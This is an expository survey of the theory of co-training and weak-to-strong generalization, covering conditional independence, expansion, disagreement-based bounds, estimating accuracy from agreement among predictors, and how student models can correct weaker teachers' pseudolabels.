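Views can share mistakes without being identical. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from language in which the two views are a phrase and its context. In a stochastic context-free grammar, which generates sentences by randomly expanding categories such as "noun phrase", these views are exactly independent once the category is known. In real language, the context also depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a noun phrase refers to a person, an organisation or a place. "Alice" and "was born in" tend to occur together even given that "Alice" is a noun phrase. Labels that are too coarse can therefore leave the views dependent.

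Course pages could have the same problem. Suppose half of them belong to lecture courses and half to seminars, and the link text shows which. "Handouts" appears on 70% of the lecture pages, 20% of the seminar pages and 15% of all other pages. Over all course pages, the rate is still 45%, so h has the same α and β as before.

Because the predictor tends to miss seminars, the threshold of 30% now gives every seminar phrase label 0. The resulting error is 11%, however many unlabeled pages the learner collects. A threshold of 17.5% would work, but the learner can't determine this from the unlabeled pairs. The pairs reveal link phrases with rates of 15%, 20% and 70%, but not that the seminars belong with the lectures.

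Some co-training guarantees replace exact conditional independence with a weaker condition called expansion. Dasgupta and colleagues suggested another relaxation but left it for future work. It would let the views share a small amount of information given the label, with an error bound that grows with that amount.

### Natural and artificial splits

Many data sets have only one view, but one can still run co-training by splitting the features into two sets, for instance by randomly assigning each word on a page to either set. If a page contains many redundant clues, each set may be nearly sufficient to predict the label. Conditional independence is harder to achieve. The words "operating" and "system" tend to appear on the same course pages, so a split that separates them creates views that are dependent given the label. Any split would give conditionally independent views if all words were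 independent given the label, as naive Bayes assumes, but real text does not satisfy that assumption.

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000), Nigam and Ghani compared algorithms on data with and without a natural, independent split of the features. When the data had such a split, algorithms that used it outperformed those that did not. All of the algorithms had unlabeled data, so this result addresses the main gap in the 1998 experiment by separating the benefit of two views from the benefit of extra pages. Without a natural split, co-training with an artificial one could still outperform algorithms that used no split, but this does not guarantee that every artificial split will help.

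Krogel and Scheffer (2004), in *Multi-Relational Learning, Text Mining, and Semi-Supervised Learning for Functional Genomics*, studied co-training among several methods on biology tasks from the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. They reported both positive and negative results for the methods they tried. Their entries won one task in 2001 and part of another in 2002, but those rankings do not measure what co-training contributed.

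A user could try to check the premises before relying on them. Ling, Du and Zhou (2009) propose testing sufficiency by training classifiers on the whole data set, with each view alone and with both together. They count the views as sufficient if all three accuracies exceed a chosen level, such as 90%. They note that conditional independence is somewhat harder to verify.

Both checks need labels, but co-training is attractive when labels are scarce. If a classifier labels all 12 test pages correctly, this shows with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is above 78%. Independence has to hold within each class, so checking it requires enough labelled examples of each. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 85 labelled course pages to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two numerical features within that class, whereas Blum and Mitchell's learner started with three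 labelled course pages.

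## Weaker conditions on views, and what agreement can reveal

Co-training can work without exact conditional independence. If unlabeled pairs link the inputs of a class closely enough, a label for one input can spread to the others, even when the two views depend strongly on each other. Blum and Mitchell described these links with a graph, which helps explain the weaker conditions that others proposed later.

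### The graph of views

The two views define a graph with a node on the left for each value of the first view and a node on the right for each value of the second. An edge joins two nodes if they occur together as the two views of some input. For web pages, the left nodes are page texts, the right nodes are link phrases, and each edge is a page. If each view is sufficient, both ends of an edge have the same label. All nodes in a connected component, meaning nodes that can reach one another along edges, must therefore share one label.

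In a small example with four page texts, A to D, and four link phrases, 1 to 4, six pairs are equally likely: A1, A2, B2, C3, D3 and D4. If each pair is an edge in a graph, the first three form one component and the last three form another. There are 256 ways to label the eight nodes, but only four give both ends of every edge the same label. A learner that knows B2 is a course page can deduce that A1 is one too, although they share neither text nor link phrase. The learner can find the components from unlabeled pairs, but it needs labels to determine the class of each component.

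Suppose the components contain shares P₁, P₂ and so on of all inputs. After m random labels, the probability that the learner cannot deduce the label of a new input is

Σ_j P_j(1 − P_j)^m.

For the small graph, this is (1/2)^m, or about 3% after five labels. The number of labels needed rises steeply with the number of components, as the table shows for components of equal size.

| Components | Labels needed to leave at most 5% of inputs undecided |
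| --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 |

Identical views with 1,000 equally common values produce the last row, because each value occurs only with its own copy.

A real learner sees only a sample of the pairs, so some components look split. If the sample lacks A2, for example, A1 appears to have no connection to B2. The number of pairs the learner needs depends on each component's minimum cut, the set of edges with the smallest total probability whose removal would split the component. If that probability is at least α for every component and each view has N values, a theorem by Karger implies that on the order of (log N)/α unlabeled pairs are enough.

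Suppose each view has 1,000 values, half of them positive, and every pair with matching labels is equally likely. There are 500,000 such pairs, but 10,000 random draws connect each class into a single component about 91% of the time. But if a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 were the only link between two halves of a class, the learner would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

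Deducing labels along edges also requires every edge to be correct. If one page in the small graph combined text B with phrase 3, all eight nodes would form a single component, and the learner would give every page the same label.

### Expansion

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, require every part of a class to have enough links to the rest of it. Let S₁ be the set of first-view values that one classifier confidently labels positive, and S₂ the corresponding set for the other classifier on the second view. The distribution of positive inputs is *ε-expanding* if, for all such sets,

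Pr(S₁ ⊕ S₂) ≥ ε · min[Pr(S₁ ∧ S₂), Pr(¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂)].

The left side is the share of positive inputs on which exactly one classifier is confident. The right side contains the shares on which both are confident and on which neither is. Here ε measures the strength of the expansion, not the target error.

Each classifier can learn from the inputs on which only the other is confident. Suppose both classifiers are confident on 10% of positive inputs, exactly one on 5%, and neither on 85%. In the next round, both train on the 15% on which at least one was confident, treating all these inputs as positive. If they learn perfectly, both become confident on all 15%.

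With perfect learners, the share of examples on which both are confident grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε per round as long as it is no larger than the share on which neither is confident. Once it passes one half, the remaining share shrinks by at least the same factor per round. For ε = 0.5, the share on which both are confident therefore grows from 1% to 99% in at most 20 rounds.

Real learners miss some of the inputs they train on. Balcan and colleagues show that the confident sets still grow if each learner's error is small compared with ε times the target error. If the initial sets cover a share ρ of inputs, their theorem allows on the order of 1/(ερ) rounds for the early growth, but the growth in their proof is geometric, so on the order of log(1/ρ)/ε rounds are enough.

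A connected class can still expand very poorly. Suppose 1,000 equally likely positive pairs form a chain, with each pair sharing one value with the next. If both classifiers are confident on about the first half of the chain, only one pair connects that half to the rest, so ε is at most about 0.002. A label would eventually spread along the whole chain, but only by a few pairs per round.

The definition can also be limited to the confident sets that the hypothesis classes allow. This matters because two web pages rarely have identical text, so the raw graph might consist mostly of isolated edges. A learner that groups similar texts merges their nodes, which can connect the groups.

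Balcan and colleagues give an example in which each view has many clusters and each cluster in one view occurs with only three in the other. Suppose there are 5,000 positive clusters per view. In one step, a label for one cluster in the first view reaches three of the 5,000 in the second, or 0.06%. If every second-view cluster also has three partners, each newly reached cluster adds at most two more, so reaching all 10,000 clusters takes at least 12 steps. Under conditional independence, each positive cluster would occur with every positive cluster in the other view, so one step would reach all 5,000 of them. Expansion therefore explains why co-training might need many rounds, which the original theorem did not.

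### Why confident mistakes spread

The proof also assumes that the learners are never confident and wrong. In each round, a learner receives examples that are all supposed to be positive, and it must return a set that contains no negatives. If the positives fill an axis-parallel rectangle, for example, the learner can return the smallest rectangle around its examples, which always lies inside the true one. Few hypothesis classes can be learned this way. Blum and Mitchell's theorem makes a weaker assumption about the learners, which only have to tolerate random label noise, but a stronger one about the views.

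Without this assumption, the expansion that spreads correct labels also spreads mistakes. Once a negative page enters the confident set, the learners treat it as positive and may then label its neighbours positive too. Balcan and colleagues analyse this heuristically, without proving a theorem. Let *cov* be the share of positives in the confident region and *opp* the share of negatives wrongly included in it. They assume both shares expand at the same rate and a small fraction η of new links cross between the classes.

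At first, cov doubles every few rounds while opp stays small. Each share grows in proportion to its size times the part left to cover, so cov slows as it approaches 1, while opp is still accelerating. The two grow equally fast when cov + opp = 1, for instance at 90% and 10%. If the classes are equally common, overall accuracy peaks at that point and then falls. At the peak, the confident region contains exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that knew the classes were balanced could stop when the region reached that size.

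They simulated this on random graphs with 5,000 clusters of each class in each view. Every first-view cluster had three links, each leading to the wrong class with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. At all three noise levels, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking roughly where the heuristic predicted. They built these graphs to match the theory, so the experiment does not show how mistakes spread in real data.

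### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, had already relaxed conditional independence to weak dependence. Later papers describe his condition in two ways that are not equivalent. In the account by Balcan and colleagues, there is some α > 0 such that, among positive inputs,

Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α · Pr(S₂)

for all sets S₁ and S₂. Every combination of values must occur at least α times as often as it would under independence.

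This condition is weaker than independence but still allows learning in one step. Suppose α = 0.2 and the first classifier is confident on a tiny set S₁. If a second-view classifier is trained on the inputs in S₁ until it misses only 1% of them, the second-view values it misses can make up at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%, of all positives. The example with three partners per cluster violates this condition because most pairs of clusters never occur together, but it can still expand.

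*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) instead defines weak dependence by an upper bound, requiring that no combination occur more than τ times as often as it would under independence. This condition guarantees growth only when the confident sets are small. If S₁ and S₂ each cover a share s of positives, both classifiers are confident on at most τs² of them, so exactly one is confident on at least 2s(1 − τs), a bound that reaches zero at s = 1/τ.

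Suppose that half of the course pages belong to lectures and half to seminars, that the two halves share no texts or link phrases, and that the views are independent within each half. The upper bound holds with τ = 2, but a label for a lecture page never spreads to the seminar pages. Wang and Zhou treat the upper bound as sufficient for labels to keep spreading, but it is not sufficient in this example, which the lower bound rules out.

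### Disagreement between learners

Wang and Zhou's own condition concerns how often two classifiers disagree, whether they use different views or apply different algorithms to the same view. If the first classifier labels examples for the second, its labels help only where it is right and the second is wrong. The two disagree on those inputs, but they also disagree where the first is wrong and the second is right.

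Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the initial classifiers. The theorem guarantees an improvement in the first round only if the share of inputs on which they disagree exceeds both e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2. If both err on 20% of inputs, they must disagree on more than 30%. With two labels, they disagree on 40% if they never err on the same input, and on 32% if their errors are independent. For any two classifiers with equal error rates and two labels, the condition requires that fewer than a quarter of each classifier's errors fall on inputs the other also gets wrong.

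A learner can estimate disagreement from unlabeled inputs, but the condition also depends on the classifiers' error rates, which the learner cannot observe directly. For example, a disagreement of 32% would satisfy the condition if both classifiers had 20% error, but violate it if both had 25%.

The analysis also explains why co-training stops improving. As the classifiers label more inputs for each other, they tend to become more alike, so each learns less from the other. Wang and Zhou prove that the classifiers' disagreement and error rates both converge. The classifiers may not reach the correct rule, because each trains partly on the other's mistakes. Even for conditionally independent views, the theorem guarantees improvement only until the errors have fallen to between one half and three quarters of their initial values. Blum and Mitchell's theorem has no such limit, but it makes full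 use of independence.

In one experiment, Wang and Zhou used only the page text from the 1998 web-page data and paired a support vector machine with either naive Bayes or a neural network. On average over 100 runs, the support vector machine disagreed more with naive Bayes and also improved more when paired with it. This fits the theory, but the two partners may also have differed in other ways, such as accuracy.

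Wang and Zhou also give a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to label a given pool of inputs correctly. Each view has a graph whose nodes are the inputs and whose edges join inputs that are similar in that view. If edges join only inputs with the same label, the condition is that every unlabeled input has a path to a labeled one, and the path can combine edges from both graphs. This is weaker than expansion because one path of any length is enough. If some edges join different classes, the correct labels must also outweigh the wrong ones at every input they reach, which the learner cannot verify without knowing the labels.

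They also drop the assumption that the views are sufficient. Suppose the best possible classifiers on the two views have errors of 5% each and disagree on 6% of inputs. Then on (5 + 5 + 6)/2 = 8% of inputs, at least one of the two is wrong. If every input receives a confident pseudolabel that matches one of these best classifiers, at most 8% of the pseudolabels are wrong. Under further conditions on the hypothesis classes, the final error is at most slightly above 8%. This guarantee is worse than the 5% error that enough correct labels would allow on either view alone.

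### From pairs of views to neighbourhoods

Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, use expansion with a neighbourhood for each input instead of a second view. Two photographs might be neighbours, for example, if small changes such as cropping or recolouring could make them nearly identical. Edges now join neighbouring inputs rather than two views of the same input.

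Let P_i be the distribution of inputs in class i, and let N(S) be the set of all neighbours of inputs in S. Expansion requires that, for every sufficiently small set S in the class,

P_i(N(S)) ≥ c · P_i(S), with c > 1.

This can correct a teacher's mistakes. Suppose every subset containing up to 20% of a class expands by a factor of at least 3, and the teacher's pseudolabels are wrong on 10% of the class. A student model trains on these pseudolabels but must give each input the same label as all its neighbours. Let E be the set of inputs in the class that the student mislabels.

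Since all neighbours of E within the class are also in E, E cannot expand. It must therefore either be empty or contain more than 20% of the class. If it contains more than 20%, then a part of E containing 20% of the class has neighbours that cover at least 60% of the class, and these are all in E too. So the student mislabels either none of the class or at least 60% of it. Because 10% of the pseudolabels are wrong, a fully correct student disagrees with 10% of them, while a student that mislabels at least 60% of the class disagrees with at least 50%. The student with the fewest disagreements therefore labels the whole class correctly.

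The same example also requires neighbouring inputs to belong to the same class. Otherwise, treating neighbours alike would force mistakes. In choosing which inputs count as neighbours, the user therefore makes an assumption about their labels. Mirroring a photograph rarely changes whether it shows a cat, but mirroring a chest scan changes which lung appears to have a tumour.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the guarantees of Wei and colleagues require the student to be *adversarially robust*, meaning that it gives the same label to every point in an input's neighbourhood. This is a strong requirement for a real network, and Lang and colleagues replace it with robustness on average.

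### Counting what the views reveal

Expansion is a weaker condition than independence, but a user may still want to know whether independence holds. Testing it directly requires labels. Without labels, a user can get indirect evidence by measuring how often predictors on different views agree.

If v predictors each answer 0 or 1, there are 2^v possible patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so unlimited unlabeled data provide 2^v − 1 separate numbers. If the predictors are independent given the label, 2v + 1 unknowns determine all of these frequencies: the share of positive inputs and each predictor's error rate on each class.

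| Predictors | Observable numbers | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

With two predictors, many combinations of error rates produce the same frequencies. Hall and Zhou's *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture* (2003) studied the problem without restricting views to two values. It found that two views leave a family of solutions with two free parameters, which matches the gap in the two-valued case between five unknowns and three independent frequencies. Three or more views determine the solution under mild conditions, except for which class has which name.

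With two views, the theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues still bounds the error of two classifiers that almost always agree, but it does not determine how that error is divided between them.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) uses three views that are independent within each class to estimate a model's error from unlabeled data. The method allows the unlabeled data to follow a very different distribution from the training data, and it covers more than two classes and losses based on predicted probabilities. Because the views are independent within a class, the average of the product of their scores in that class equals the product of their average scores. This gives equations that link observable averages to each view's unknown average scores in each class.

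The number of unlabeled inputs needed grows with the number of classes but not with the number of features. It also grows without limit as the views become less informative. If all three views were independent of the label as well as of one another, we could learn nothing about the error from the equations.

### Three predictors with known answers

The calculation is simplest when the two classes are equally common and each predictor errs equally often in both. In that case, if labels and answers are coded as +1 and −1, a predictor with accuracy a has correlation r = 2a − 1 with the label. If two predictors' errors are independent given the label, the correlation between the predictors is the product of their correlations with the label.

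Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the correlations with the label are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Without labels, the learner can observe only the correlations between predictors:

- c₁₂ = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because predictors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs.
- c₁₃ = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, from 66% agreement.
- c₂₃ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, from 62% agreement.

To recover r₁, multiply the two correlations that involve predictor 1 and divide by the third:

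r₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So r₁ is 0.8 and the first predictor's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives r₂² = 0.36 and r₃² = 0.16, so the other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. Reversing all three signs also fits the data, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A user who knows that the predictors are better than chance can rule this out.

The first two predictors alone would not be enough, because their correlation of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%, or 85% for both.

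Weak predictors make the division unreliable. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs, the sampling error in each correlation is about 0.01, which is small compared with a correlation of 0.24. But if all three predictors were 55% accurate, each true correlation would be 0.01, about as large as its sampling error.

### A shared error

Suppose the inputs are scans, and predictors 2 and 3 both tend to fail on blurred ones. They are both wrong on 14% of scans, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. Their individual accuracies stay the same, and predictor 1 still errs independently of both. Predictors 2 and 3 now agree on 78% of scans, so c₂₃ rises from 0.24 to 0.56, while the other two correlations do not change. The same formulas now give very different accuracy estimates.

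| Predictor | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 76% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 70% | 81% |

The best predictor, predictor 1, appears to be the worst because the formulas estimate accuracy from agreement. When predictors 2 and 3 fail on the same scans, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and predictor 1's disagreement with them lowers its own.

More unlabeled scans would not reveal the mistake, because three independent predictors with the estimated accuracies would produce the same frequencies for all eight patterns of answers. A learner that used the estimates would give predictor 2 the most weight, and its confidence in that choice would increase with the sample size.

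*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) proves that three binary predictors with independent errors leave only two possible sets of accuracies, and describes its method as "self-alarming" when independence fails. Some failures produce impossible answers. If predictors 2 and 3 were wrong together on more than about 16.7% of scans, the formula would give predictor 2 an accuracy above 100%. At 14%, however, the frequencies are exactly what independent predictors could produce, so they cannot reveal the failure.

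### What a fourth predictor adds

Four predictors provide surplus data to test the model. In the symmetric example, independence implies that

c₁₂ · c₃₄ = c₁₃ · c₂₄ = c₁₄ · c₂₃.

If all errors are independent given the label, each product contains the correlations of all four predictors with the label, so the three products must be equal. A fourth predictor with accuracy 75%, independent of the others given the label, has correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with predictors 1, 2 and 3. Under the independence model, each product would be 0.096. With the shared error, the first two are still 0.096 but the third is 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224, so the learner can detect that the model is wrong.

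The learner cannot tell which predictors share errors. The same frequencies would arise if predictors 2 and 3 erred independently, with accuracies of 96% and 81%, while predictors 1 and 4 shared errors and had accuracies of 76% and 66%. The two explanations match on every pattern of four answers, not just on the pairwise correlations. To choose between them, the learner needs labels or some reason to trust a particular pair.

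Shared errors sometimes come from hidden subclasses, like the lectures and seminars among the course pages. Steinhardt and Liang adapt their method to this case. The views must be independent once the subclass is known, and each view must have enough different outputs to distinguish the subclasses. A view that only records whether a page contains "handouts" has two possible outputs, so it cannot separate lectures, seminars and other pages, but the full text might. The user also has to know which subclasses belong to which label.

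Even when four predictors pass the test, their estimated accuracies may be wrong. The test can show only that the data fit some hidden division of the inputs into two groups, with the predictors independent within each group. That division may not be the one the user cares about.

Suppose a hospital made its scans on two machines, and which machine was used matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients. Four models meant to detect tumours have instead learned to recognise the machine, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%, and their errors are independent once the machine is known. All three products are then equal, and the method estimates 90% accuracy for the first model. If that model's errors about the machine are unrelated to the diagnosis, its accuracy on tumours is only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Even a million unlabeled scans would not reveal this gap, but on 50 labelled scans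 the model would make about 13 mistakes, compared with the five expected at 90% accuracy.

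## What carries over to weak-to-strong training

A pseudolabel can come from a model weaker than the one it trains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned large language models on the answers of much smaller ones. They did this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers can already test a version of that problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one.

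A small pretrained model, the teacher, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new inputs. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains only on these pseudolabels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the comparison copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the performance gap between the teacher and the comparison copy.

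With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was only about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised it to nearly 80% by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the pseudolabels. On reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

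The student's improvement over the teacher is surprising, since its training rewards it for copying the teacher. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the pseudolabels should produce a perfect copy and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this in practice. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had finished one pass through the data.

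### Two worlds with the same pseudolabels

Suppose the teacher is right about every input in one world, and wrong about a share a of inputs in another. The inputs and the pseudolabels are the same in both worlds, so the student ends up with the same classifier. Wherever the correct labels differ between the worlds, its answer is wrong in at least one of them. Therefore

(student's error in the first world) + (student's error in the second world) ≥ a.

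If a = 20%, a student with 5% error in the second world has at least 15% error in the first, where a copy of the teacher would make no mistakes. Adding unlabeled inputs or using a more capable student does not change this.

The argument also applies to pretrained students if pretraining was the same in both worlds. Pretraining can bias a student towards one world, and weak-to-strong training works when that world is the actual one.

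When there are only two labels, every disagreement between student and teacher either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer, so

student's error = teacher's error − share corrected + share spoiled.

The student beats its teacher only if it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. We can count the disagreements on unlabeled inputs, but we can't tell from the count how often the student is right. This may explain why adding the confidence term, which encourages disagreement, helped most when the student was far stronger than the teacher and gave slightly worse results than plain training for smaller students.

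Several analyses make assumptions that settle how the student's disagreements with the teacher split between corrections and new errors. They bound the student's error by the teacher's error minus the *misfit* (the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the pseudolabels), plus a residual. In the two-label equation, the residual is twice the share of examples that the teacher labels correctly and the student gets wrong. For regression with squared error, the residual is zero if the student's hypothesis class is convex and contains the correct rule. The student is then the member of the class closest to the teacher, and moving from the teacher to that member also reduces the distance to the correct rule.

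*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that such analyses often assume the correct rule lies in the student's class, and that they don't explain why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher. The assumption also excludes the first world, where the teacher is right about everything, whenever the student can't fit the teacher exactly. The correct rule in that world is the teacher's own, which lies outside the student's class.

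### Mistakes the student cannot copy

Lang and colleagues give conditions under which a student classifier can correct its teacher. In their running example, a crude teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise abstains. They want to explain *pseudolabel correction*, where the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on reviews the teacher labelled, and *coverage expansion*, where the student does well on reviews the teacher skipped.

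A student that only counts words can fit every pseudolabel by checking for those two words, and then it learns nothing else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. This student did not reproduce the teacher's labels exactly.

Standard theories of noisy labels do not describe this situation because they assume random errors, whereas the teacher always gives the same review the same label. Lang and colleagues show that an earlier bound, by Fu and colleagues (2020), guarantees little here. For a teacher that labels 20% of reviews and is wrong on 10% of those, the bound guarantees only that the student's error is at most 87%.

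Their own conditions concern neighbours, which in this example are paraphrases. Among the reviews of one true class that the teacher labelled, α is the share it got wrong. A student is *robust* at a review if it gives the review and all its paraphrases the same label. Expansion here connects the teacher's correct labels to its mistakes. If a large enough set makes up a share s of the correctly labelled reviews, its paraphrases must include at least a share c·s of the wrongly labelled ones. This only has to hold for sets on which some student in the hypothesis class is both right and robust.

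Suppose the student is robust everywhere and right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled reviews. Paraphrases of those reviews cover at least 3c/4 of the teacher's mistakes, and the student labels these correctly too. It therefore corrects mistakes on at least a share 3cα/4 of the class. All its other disagreements with the teacher are spoiled answers, so

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

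The full theorem adds a term equal to 2α/(1 − 2α) times the fraction of reviews on which the student is not robust. To guarantee the three quarters, it requires that the student disagrees with the teacher, or is not robust, on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the reviews.

The theorems also extend to students that are robust only on average, meaning that they give most reviews the same label as most of their paraphrases. If a student labels a random review and a random paraphrase of it differently 1% of the time, then at most 10% of reviews can have a different label from more than a tenth of their paraphrases. This extension requires that expansion still hold after a small share of the links between paraphrases are removed.

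They tested the theory on the IMDb collection of film reviews. The table gives the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The bounds, which come from a tighter version of the theorem, correctly distinguish the class where the student improved on the teacher from the class where it did not. If the figures in each column belong to the same run, the two-label equation implies that the student corrected about 86% of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews and changed few right answers to wrong ones. By the same calculation, it corrected the teacher's mistakes on 13.5% of all positive reviews but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.5%.

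Of the reviews the teacher skipped, the student mislabelled 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, against bounds of 37% and 33%. The reasoning behind these bounds is similar. If a robust student mislabels a skipped review, it also mislabels that review's paraphrases, and so disagrees with the teacher on those the teacher labelled correctly. A student that rarely disagrees with its teacher therefore cannot mislabel many skipped reviews. The theorem holds for any share of skipped reviews, whereas a direct adaptation of Wei and colleagues' result requires the teacher to label at least two thirds of the reviews.

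These results come from one data set and one very simple teacher. Lang and colleagues used a heuristic to search for the worst-expanding set because an exact search is intractable. They also needed correct labels to measure expansion, since it is defined between the examples the teacher labels correctly and those it gets wrong. A user with only pseudolabels could not tell which column of the table applied.

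The two-world argument explains why. If the teacher were right about all these reviews, many pairs of paraphrases would have opposite correct labels, and a robust student would get one review in each pair wrong. We can easily dismiss that world for film reviews because a paraphrase rarely changes the verdict, but that is a belief about labels, which we cannot get from the reviews alone.

### Independent views as a special case

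Blum and Mitchell's result for co-training follows from the same theorems. Suppose the teacher sees only the first view and the student only the second, and call two inputs neighbours if they have the same second view. The student gives neighbours the same prediction, so it is perfectly robust.

If the views are independent given the label, any set of second views makes up the same share of the inputs the teacher labelled correctly, labelled wrongly or skipped. So c is 1, even for very small sets. Within each class, the bound for both labelled and skipped inputs becomes

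student's error ≤ (disagreement with teacher − α)/(1 − 2α).

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of a class and the student disagrees with it on 26%, the student's error is at most 10%. A perfect student would disagree with the teacher on exactly 20%, and no student that uses only the second view can disagree less. Fitting the pseudolabels as closely as possible therefore leads to the correct labels.

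In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, teacher and student read the same text, so the student can pick up the cues that mislead its teacher. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them.

### When to stop training

A student with access to the teacher's cues may still learn the correct rule first and the teacher's mistakes later. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this for a simplified image problem in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Each image has easy signals of its label, hard ones, or both, along with random noise. The teacher is a linear network, which can do no better than guess on images with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal.

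If 10% of images have only hard signals, the teacher guesses on these and is wrong on at least 5% of all images. But it can correctly label images with both signals by using the easy one, and the student can learn the hard signal from these images. The student can then label the images that have only hard signals. As in co-training, some inputs must contain both what the teacher recognises and what it does not, and the proof requires images with both signals to be much more common than images with only hard ones.

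With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error while still disagreeing with some incorrect pseudolabels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student fitted every pseudolabel, its error returned to about the teacher's level. With less data, the student fits every pseudolabel partly by memorising noise, which can be harmless or ruin its accuracy, depending on the amount of data.

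More pseudolabels can also hurt. Suppose teacher and student are linear models with the same features. Once the student has as many independent pseudolabelled inputs as it has coefficients, it can fit them exactly only by reproducing the teacher, so it can't do better than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies students of this kind and students of varying width, a measure of model size. In one regime, the student beats its teacher only if the number of pseudolabels lies within a bounded interval. In another, the student must exceed a certain width to beat its teacher, and then more pseudolabels help.

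A student has to fit its pseudolabels, whereas an idealised semi-supervised learner can ignore whatever it doesn't need to know about the inputs. Someone therefore has to decide when the student should stop training. Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to choose when to stop would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks than training to the end. Using pseudolabels to choose recovered only about 5 points more.

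### When the student's data differ from the teacher's

The results so far assume that the teacher's and student's inputs come from the same distribution. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) drop this assumption in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In their example, the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, but a minority of photographs have the opposite background. The share of these minority photographs may differ between the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data.

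The analysis uses linear regression on pretrained features. The teacher and student could both learn the correct rule from enough correct labels, but the student's features separate the animal from the background better, so it makes better use of limited data. If the minority shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher given enough pseudolabels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited pseudolabels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

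For a hospital, the minority might be scans from portable machines, which could be rare in an old labelled collection and common among new scans. Collecting more new scans would not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, only on the examples it is most confident about. This requires no record of which group an input belongs to, and they report consistent gains over ordinary weak-to-strong training for ten pairs of models on several image benchmarks. The method assumes that the student's confident answers are mostly right, and this assumption can fail when a background misleads both models.

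Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, consider a different shift, in which a language model answers each question using one of several hidden "concepts" and alignment only changes how often it uses each. The learner has the strong model's unaligned answers and weak labels from a small, aligned but biased model. They prove that fitting a mixture of the two does not converge to the aligned strong model, however much data the learner has.

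A second method, label refinement, shows the strong model some questions with weak labels and asks it for a new answer. The examples help the model work out which concept to use, but it sometimes infers the wrong one. Suppose the aligned model would always solve problems carefully, and the examples lead the strong model to do so 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels come from some other concept, and producing more labels this way does not lower that share.

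Under these assumptions, the data determine the aligned model, so this is not an impossibility result of the two-world kind. Somerstep and colleagues construct a procedure that converges to the aligned model by deconvolution, which means undoing a known mixing of distributions. The procedure requires knowing the mathematical form of each concept's answers, and they do not present it as practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

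### Choosing labels and teachers

One way to deal with a teacher's mistakes is to remove them before the student trains. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers that the network scores highest. For general knowledge, they trained the network on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions and used it to filter answers to five other sets. About 98% of the answers it kept were correct.

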